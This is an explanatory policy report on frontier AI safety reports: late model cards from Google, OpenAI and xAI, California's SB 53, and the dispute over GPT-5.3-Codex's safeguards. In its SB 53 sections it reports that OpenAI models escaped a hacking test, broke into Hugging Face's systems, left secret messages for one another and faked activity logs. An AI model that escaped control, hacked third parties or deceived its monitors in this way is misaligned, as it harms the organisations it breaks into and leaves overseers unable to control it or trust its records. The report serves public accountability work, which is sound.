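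In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that none of this amounts to oversight. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to decline the work under the rules for financial auditors. METR is also small, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. This last objection is the hardest to answer, because an evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to avoid displeasing it. So far, METR has been more critical than that incentive would suggest. It has publicly called one section of a risk report inadequately supported and another far from adequate.

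Evaluators may also have little to verify. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. An accountant can check a balance sheet against settled rules, but there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public, so that more people can work out what the standards should be.

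Outside evaluators can assess several companies at once, without waiting for a company's trigger. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the AI agents that four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, used internally between 16 February and 16 March. The evaluators set the same window for all four, so the timing of the assessment did not depend on any company's view of its own thresholds.

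### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties public reporting to model releases. OpenAI tests each frontier model it plans to deploy for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cyberattack and AI self-improvement. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews whether the model has reached the "High" or "Critical" level, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. A model at "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, while one at "Critical" needs them during development too. OpenAI promises to publish its test results with major releases, and to add information on safeguards if the model has reached "High". Its use of these thresholds has caused one public dispute, over GPT-5.3-Codex.

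The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one. When a model reaches a level, the company reviews the safety case internally before release and, for some capabilities, before large-scale internal deployment. If a model poses a serious risk that the company has not dealt with, Google DeepMind aims to inform the appropriate government authorities, but it does not promise a public report at that point.

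In both companies, as at Anthropic, employees decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The clearest difference is when the companies report. A company that reports only at release can fail to publish, and several have released models with a late report or none. Williams and Freund also wrote in early 2026 that no other leading company gave structured explanations of its decisions to proceed, as Anthropic does in its risk reports, or gave them for internal models.

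### More candid reports or weaker promises

Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, listed version 3 among the company's failings because it "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when Anthropic cannot show that risks are under control. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Williams and Freund also viewed it negatively at first, worrying that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks and that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the reports. A pause would also have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and they doubt that a risk report disclosing high risk would get the same attention.

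They ended up more favourable because they did not think the old promise would have held. Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, or used its escape clause and argued that the extra risk was small even if it was not. They preferred Anthropic to drop the promise openly and publish more. The history of the AI R&D-4 threshold supports their view. A model crossing it was supposed to trigger a report, but Anthropic found it harder and harder to say whether one had, and removed the threshold before ever declaring a crossing.

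The two risk reports so far also contain information a company would rather not publish. In August, Anthropic disclosed that a gap in the filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and it revised its earlier assessment of that risk. It also disclosed that AI agents with access to sensitive resources had on one occasion run without monitoring or restrictions. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the new policy, found the report candid. These disclosures came out because a report was due, and none of them depended on a capability threshold.

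The case against version 3 is stronger on what happens after a report. On paper, the old policy required stronger safeguards or a pause when a model crossed a threshold. Now Anthropic can publish a report describing high risk, explain why it is continuing, and still comply with its policy. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have softened this without giving up much, for example by requiring board approval to deploy models above a certain level of ability. It could also make external review compulsory for any significantly redacted report, whatever the model's abilities. METR has already reviewed sections of both risk reports, though no rule required it, so this would mostly commit Anthropic to continuing what it does now.

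## AI model safety reports that came late or not at all

Google, OpenAI and xAI each released a major model in 2025 without the safety report that developers usually publish at release. All three had promised at the Seoul summit to report publicly on their models' abilities and risks. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) counted 1,493 results from developers' own tests of their models' social impacts, 87% of which were published when the model was released. Later results tended to be fuller but less useful, because people may already have chosen a model without them. OpenAI published its fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after releasing the model.

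### Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, according to Promptfoo (2025), a company that tests AI models' security. Google said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but it published no model card. TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) explained that Google considered the release "experimental" and published reports only on models past that stage. On 2 April, Google told Fortune that a card was "forthcoming" and that it had tested the model before release. A week later, Google still had not published the card, according to Nolan and Kahn's *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025).

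In 2023, Google promised the White House that it would publish reports on all major releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. Google's advertising for Gemini 2.5 Pro made it hard to argue that the promise didn't cover the model.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, 22 days after the model's launch. The six-page card left the results of dangerous-capability tests for a later report. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager" and saw "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google called any suggestion it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". Google promised a fuller technical report once the whole model family was generally available.

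Google had added the missing results to the model card by 9 May, after the public had been using the model for up to 45 days. They showed that the model had reached an alert threshold for cyberattack, Google's early warning that a critical level may be near. In one set of attack tests, the model had solved 75 of 76 easy challenges, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, but planned to test models more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

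A longer report followed in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust", according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025). Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. The company had earlier declined to confirm whether the institute took part.

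### OpenAI's GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a safety report and did not plan to publish one. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model" and so would not get its own system card (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, scored higher than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

GPT-4.1 was not OpenAI's most capable model. Google's May model card collected competitors' published scores, and o3 was well ahead of GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science questions (83.3% to 66.3%) and on fixing real software (69.1% to 54.6%). The White House promise covered only models that advanced the state of the art, so OpenAI had a fair case that the promise did not require a report on GPT-4.1.

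But OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an earlier model whose tests had shown some risks below the company's limit for release. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had exceeded that limit. The report on o3 and o4-mini, released the same week, helps a little, because if o3 is better than GPT-4.1 at every dangerous task and stays below a threshold, GPT-4.1 probably does too. But the report doesn't show how readily GPT-4.1 refuses harmful requests, which depends on how OpenAI trained each model as well as how capable it is.

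### xAI's Grok 4 and Grok 4.5

Elon Musk presented Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 as "better than Ph.D. level" (Axios, 2025, *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"*). His company, xAI, published no safety report and did not answer Fortune's questions about whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

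Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the missing report "reckless", and Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", in a post quoted in Storyboard18's *OpenAI and Anthropic warn* (2025). Both worked for competitors, but Marks was right to ask which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly and whether the results called for more safeguards. Users were already finding that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions, and xAI changed the model's instructions after the launch.

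xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, 42 days after the launch. It came out at about the same time as a new risk framework, which drew more criticism than the card. Under the framework, xAI could release a model if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a blog post, objected that this test had almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment.

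A year later the company, by then called SpaceXAI, was late again. It launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026 (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026) without a model card, although it had published cards for Grok 4 and 4.1 (*Model Drop*, a newsletter post). The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this may have broken SB 53, which requires a report at release (Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*).

SpaceXAI published the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) six days after launching the model. The company wrote that the card's primary purpose was to detail the model's capabilities, and most of the first half compares Grok with competing models at coding and office work. In the safety sections, the company reported that with its safeguards off, Grok 4.5 scored 80.4% on a test of exploiting known software vulnerabilities, compared with 73.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

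### What counts as a release

The delays below run from the day the public first had access.

| Model | Access began | What the developer published | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Six-page card, 16 April | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Dangerous-capability results, by 9 May | Up to 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Longer report, late June | About 90 |
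| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card | None planned |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Card, 20 August | 42 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | Card, 14 July | 6 |

Google would dispute its rows in the table, because its own rule did not require the full report until the model family was generally available. One reason for such a rule is that a developer may still be changing an experimental model, so an early report could describe a version that is soon replaced. Google replaced the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in May, for example.

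The developer decides whether to call a model a "preview", and that label does not limit who uses it. In April, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was still a "preview", Google said it was making the model widely available to American college students. The British lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, which outsiders can check.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, releases a new preview every three months and makes each model generally available four months after its preview. If it reports only at general availability, its newest model will never have a report, because the next preview always comes out first. Larkfield would have kept its promise, but people would always be using its most capable model without knowing what the tests had found.

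OpenAI published a safety report for GPT-4.5 even though it called the model a "research preview." The *GPT-4.5 System Card* describes extensive safety tests before deployment.

### Small updates

Developers have a good case that small updates do not merit a full report, because thorough testing takes a lot of experts' time. Anthropic had nine biologists and two chemists test whether Claude Opus 4.7 could help with known weapons. Repeating that for every minor revision would take experts away from models that had changed more.

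When Google revised Gemini 2.5 Pro in May, it repeated some of its cyberattack tests and relied on the March results for other areas, because cyberattack was the only area in which the March version had reached an alert threshold. On the main benchmark, the new version solved 22 of 48 challenges, compared with 21 for the old one. A complete set of new tests would probably have added little information.

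Similarly, OpenAI published a short addendum to an earlier report for GPT-5.1, updating its basic safety measurements and covering mental health and users' emotional dependence on the model. It could have done the same for GPT-4.1.

Updates still need some testing because a small change in training can change a model's behaviour considerably. Bankston worried that Google's promise of a fuller report "once per model family" would leave out versions adapted for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model. An addendum solves most of this problem if the developer explains what it changed, which tests it repeated and why it thought the others unnecessary.

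### Who publishes reports in 2026

Google now publishes model cards even for its smaller models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and an audio model. SpaceXAI published xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) in April, and the later *Grok 4.6 Model Card* is nearly twice as long as the one for Grok 4.5.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the widest comparison. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published it in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. The overall grades also cover military work and the treatment of whistleblowers, among other things, so they are a poor measure of reporting alone. The index is more useful for its record of what each company had published about its flagship model in five areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated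 AI research, misalignment and manipulation.

| Company | Flagship model | Areas with published results, out of 5 | Risk assessment grade | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 4 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | C+ | C |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 4 | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | 4 | D- | F |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | 0 | F | D- |
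| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen 3.5 Max | 0 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | V4 | 0 | F | F |
| Mistral | Large 3 | 0 | F | F |

OpenAI's overall grade appears as C+ elsewhere in the index, with the same score of 2.28 out of 4.3. Z.ai published a score on one public cybersecurity benchmark, but not as a risk assessment.

Meta's safety reporting improved the most. Critics had said that its 2025 model card for Llama 4 gave as little detail as Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In its report on Muse Spark, Meta disclosed that without safeguards, the model met Meta's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and argued that its safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

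Three of the four companies with no published results are Chinese and one is French, so Chinese regulation cannot be the whole explanation. China requires AI companies to file information with the authorities and assess security before deployment, but the institute found no binding national rule there that explicitly addresses the severe risks these tests cover. The index relies mainly on public documents, so it may have missed any tests the companies ran privately.

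DeepSeek V4, GLM-5 and Mistral Large 3 are also open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If a test after release finds a serious danger, a developer can restrict access to a model that runs only on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. The case for reporting before release is therefore strongest for these three models, whose developers published no results.

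Even the best reports have gaps. The reviewers found that no company had tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, which compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished testing a model only after it had been widely used inside the company. None of the index's 37 indicators measures how promptly a report appears, so a high grade does not show that a company publishes on time.

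### Haste, lack of staff or deliberate choice

Many critics of the 2025 delays blamed competition. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure to be first and fastest had grown. Bankston thought Google either had not finished testing or had decided to withhold its results until all users had the model.

Google's updated card offers some support for the idea that testing was unfinished. In it, Google said that tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Google tests for dangerous capabilities at regular intervals and after exceptional jumps in ability, not necessarily before every release. When it told Fortune that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before launch, it named two kinds of test that the card describes separately from the dangerous-capability tests. The dangerous-capability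 results may therefore not have existed on 25 March, although neither statement proves that they didn't.

Within a day of releasing GPT-4.1, OpenAI announced that it had decided not to publish a safety report for the model. It had enough staff to publish a report on o3 and o4-mini that same week.

A lack of staff is most plausible as an explanation at xAI, where the Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team". But if Hendrycks was right that xAI had tested Grok 4 by mid-July, the company took at least another month to publish the results. For Grok 4.5, it reported more than a dozen tests of coding, office work and research, so if it had too few people for safety reports, that was because of how it chose to assign its staff.

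Dates would help separate these explanations. Tests that finish after release point to haste, while results that sit unpublished for weeks suggest understaffing or a decision to wait. Understaffing should delay good and bad results alike, whereas a company hiding bad news would take longer to publish bad results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for model reports, asks developers to disclose how long their safety teams had to consider the results before deployment, and gives full credit only if they give at least a rough figure. The British lawmakers also asked Google for exact testing timelines.

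Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro is dated 18 November 2025, the day the model launched. That makes it harder to believe that Google's 22-day delay eight months earlier was unavoidable.

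## California's SB 53 and the reports it requires at release

Until 2026, a developer that released a model in California without a safety report broke no law, though it may have broken its own promise. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, made the report mandatory from 1 January 2026. The Assembly passed the bill 57 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, according to SF Public Press, and Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025. The California State Assembly analysis called its approach "very light-touch". Companies still choose their own thresholds and tests, but the largest must publish a safety framework and follow it. Every company the law covers must publish a model report with each release.

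### Who has to report, and what

The law defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting its affiliates. According to AGORA's copy of the law, the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law therefore covers a company that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26. A small company that fine-tunes someone else's large model appears to be exempt, because the developer itself must have used, or intend to use, that much computation.

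| Event | What the developer owes | Who receives it | Which developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| It deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model | A transparency report, before or at the same time | The public | All, with more content from large ones |
| It makes a material change to its safety framework | The new framework and a justification, within 30 days | The public | Large |
| Three months pass, or another period it has chosen | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Large |
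| It discovers a critical safety incident | A report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The same office or, in the urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police | All |

The basic transparency report contains little about safety. It gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps they took to follow their frameworks. A system card that includes all the required information counts as the report.

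The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, covering only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A report can therefore comply with the law without covering, for example, a chatbot's effects on its users' mental health.

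Only the attorney general can sue over a violation, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The penalty section names only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that publishes nothing faces no fine under it. The law does not explain how to count violations. If a late report is a single violation, SpaceXAI could owe at most $1 million for publishing Grok 4.5's model card six days after launch. In the Midas Project article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year. At that rate, $1 million is less than half an hour's revenue.

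### The words that decide when a report is due

SB 53 requires a report when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The requirement applies even if the developer calls the model a preview. If the law had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google would have had to publish a report on the day it opened the model to the public, 22 days before it released the model's first model card.

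The law makes an exception when a developer gives a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. This is sensible, because otherwise the developer would have to publish its report before sending a model to outside testers. But if Larkfield, the invented company, gave an unfinished model to 300 businesses that used it for real work and sent back comments, it could say that the main purpose was evaluation. That would be harder to believe if the businesses were paying.

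The report can appear "concurrently" with the model. When it does, users can read it before they rely on the model, but outsiders have no time to object before the release. The law gives the state no power to approve or delay a release.

The law's vaguest phrase is "substantially modified", and each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a change is big enough to require a new report. A dispute over Google's Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3, shows why that decision matters. Google updated Deep Think on 12 February 2026, and it scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google told the Midas Project that existing evaluations applied because the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro. It later said that it had also run more safety tests and that they showed the launch was safe.

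Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week later, with a separate model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think was already running on this newer model. If so, the public used a new model for seven days without a report on it. If Google's account is right, it is harder to tell whether the law required a report. A company can raise a model's score by letting it reason for longer, without retraining it, and the law is unclear on whether that counts as modifying the model.

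SB 53 requires no public report on a model that never leaves the company. The confidential summaries are meant to cover this gap, but the developer can replace the three-month schedule with any other "reasonable" one by informing the state in writing, and it has to summarise only the assessments it has made. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and only officials with a specific need may read them. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor an anonymised annual report on critical safety incidents, but it does not have to include the internal-use summaries, so the public may never learn what was in them.

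### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Five weeks after the law took effect, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which raised the question of what it means for a company to follow its own framework. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) made a more guarded claim, that OpenAI had no definitive evidence the model was at High but could not rule it out. The model passed OpenAI's cut-offs on three kinds of test: professional-level hacking puzzles, finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, and complete attacks on simulated networks. It succeeded at least once in 12 of the 15 simulated networks, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex.

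OpenAI considered passing all three necessary but not sufficient for High, partly because the simulated networks lacked the defences of a hardened target. The model also solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios set by Irregular, an outside security company. OpenAI cautiously treated the model as High anyway, which made it subject to more of the framework's requirements.

One of those requirements caused the dispute. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, crossed its own red lines, summarises what a High rating is supposed to bring:

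- tighter security
- safeguards against misuse once the model is public
- help for people defending against cyberattacks
- safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses the model heavily for its own research

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards. If so, OpenAI failed to follow its own framework, which is punishable under SB 53. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

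OpenAI had already given its defence in a note in the system card. The company said it had recently realised that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

The Midas Project's reading fits the framework's list of protections better, because the list ties misalignment safeguards to a High rating and heavy internal use without mentioning autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the wording could suggest that autonomy did not matter. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and the researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

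OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the safeguards better. A model that can break into a network but loses track of its task after an hour is unlikely to sabotage a research programme or copy itself out of the company. But the law requires a developer to comply with its published framework, so a sensible intention that the text doesn't state is a weak defence.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the case depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy. The company admitted that it had no robust test for this, and relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts. Some evidence in the system card points towards autonomy. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found the model still making progress after tens of hours of analysis. Neither finding proves that the model could have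 run a long sabotage campaign. But OpenAI assumed the model had High cyber ability because it could not rule that out, yet concluded that the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it could not measure this well.

OpenAI had been monitoring its internal use of coding models for five months, and took the results as a sign that GPT-5.3-Codex had little tendency towards misalignment. But the monitoring checked activity only after it happened, and the company acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. It therefore defended itself by arguing that the requirement did not apply.

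Under SB 53, a developer is not liable for a false or misleading statement if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. The law has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by rewriting the requirement before the release and publishing its reasons. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

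The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. A week later, Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was building an AI accountability program, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). Bonta sued OpenAI nine months after the dispute, but the suit was about cybersecurity incidents.

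### The incident that fell outside the law

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, with their usual safety filters off, and the models went looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI identified its own models as the source several days later, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

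The incident did not trigger a transparency report, because a model that breaks out has not been "deployed". The remaining reporting duty covers critical safety incidents, of which the law lists four kinds.

| Kind of incident | What else the law requires | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), changes them or takes them | Death or injury | Not what happened |
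| Harm from a catastrophic risk | The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | No reported harm on that scale |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | It happens outside a test designed to elicit this, and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

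Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The office later added that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

The first three kinds are clear enough, but Snow's conclusion is less obvious for the fourth. The law excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. The exclusion is therefore narrower than KQED suggested when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. In late August, after the hearing, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported that OpenAI's agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks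 like deception aimed at the company's monitoring, which the test was not designed to elicit.

The last condition, a "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the best argument for the state's position, because breaking into one company falls far short of causing a billion dollars of damage. But the law names an unsupervised cyberattack as one route to catastrophe, and the incident showed that the models could carry one out. The developer is the first to judge whether the condition is met, because the state can review only the reports it receives.

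Legislators had considered a broader definition of the incidents companies must report. SF Public Press, describing the provisions they traded away, summarized the final rule on hacking as "no harm, no need to report". SB 53's whistleblower protections still use a broader definition, which includes theft of a model's weights if it causes property damage. The law can therefore protect an employee who tells the attorney general about an incident that the company has no duty to report.

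The duty to follow a published framework may apply to the summer incident even though the duty to report incidents did not. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6, one of the models involved, as High for cybersecurity, and the models reportedly worked independently for days. As OpenAI interpreted its framework in February, that combination requires misalignment safeguards. Several experts told Nolan that the models might have reached "Critical", the level at which OpenAI promises to halt development until it has defined adequate safeguards.

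Johnston thought a plain reading supported this, but noted that the definition refers to unknown software flaws "of all severity levels", which the incident may not have demonstrated. OpenAI did not answer questions about the rating but promised a technical report. Nolan calls the framework, which OpenAI wrote voluntarily, a voluntary commitment. But if OpenAI uses it to comply with SB 53, the attorney general can seek a fine for breaking it.

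Officials began investigating without an incident report. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced a subpoena in August, after several states had written to OpenAI demanding transparency. California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation the same month and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

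In November, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). The state acted after Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion and announced it. Otherwise, the state might have had nothing to investigate.

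Voluntary disclosure revealed more cases. Anthropic and Meta soon reported that their own models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. But Mission Local notes that Reuters later tied OpenAI to a May incident involving a German website, which the company had not disclosed. OpenAI also limited the METR and Redwood investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. The public therefore learned much more about the models' actions than about what OpenAI knew and when.

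### Proposals to change the law

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposal. The law would cover models still in training or evaluation, and developers would have to monitor them for serious incidents. Developers would also need stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting around internal controls.

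OpenAI defines a serious incident as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would improve on current law because it doesn't require anyone to be injured, and the word "could" appears to include failed attempts. The definition would clearly cover what happened to Hugging Face.

But the definition closely follows that one case. Just before OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face intrusion, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If that model threatened nobody's confidential information, the escape would not count. A model that secretly sabotaged OpenAI's own safety research would not count either, because no third party would be involved. A definition based on loss of control would cover both cases, though it would also produce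 more reports of minor escapes.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still thought the law was strong but that the work was not finished. He believes that SB 1047, the earlier bill that Newsom vetoed, would have covered the incident. That bill would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Wiener was running for Congress and had an interest in defending his bill, but the audits would have addressed a real weakness. METR and Redwood could investigate only because OpenAI let them in, while an auditor with a legal mandate would not have needed permission.

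Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". The law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer every year, starting by 1 January 2027. This review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which the legislature would have to change by amending the law.

### New York and Illinois

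SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on how to put the law into practice. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, so it has the same weakness as SB 53 if a company writes a vague one.

New York's trigger differs from California's mainly in speed. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 gives a developer 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred, while California allows 15 days from discovery. A shorter deadline gets information to officials while they can still act on it, but only if the event counts as an incident. Because the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, the developer has some control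 over the deadline. Anthropic's 30-day deadline for internal models similarly runs from the company's own finding.

### Whether anyone checks the reports

Before SB 53 took effect, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the group predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This was largely true in the first year. A watchdog raised the GPT-5.3-Codex case, and the victim of the summer hack was the first to announce it. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

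Of these sources, only whistleblowers can see what happens inside a company. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against employees who report a violation or a serious danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But these protections cover only people whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

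Verifying that developers follow their frameworks would not be enough if the frameworks contained few commitments. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Because the framework is easy to comply with, an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had done so.

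SB 53 encourages vague promises, because a company can be fined for breaking a specific promise and is much safer promising "appropriate" measures. xAI's 2025 framework capped dishonesty on the MASK test at 50%. A week after publishing it, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% and argued that the limit did not apply to a model built for coding. Anyone could see the conflict because xAI had published a number. If SB 53 had been in force, xAI's lawyers would have had good reason to advise against publishing one.

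The state could write minimum standards. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, has argued against this because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to know what the standards should be. Gallagher accepts much of that argument but proposes a model from accounting. An independent body of experts, supervised by a federal regulator, writes the rules for American companies' accounts, so neither politicians nor the companies draft them. AI has no comparable body, and AI experts agree much less about how to measure the risks than accountants do about how to record a sale.

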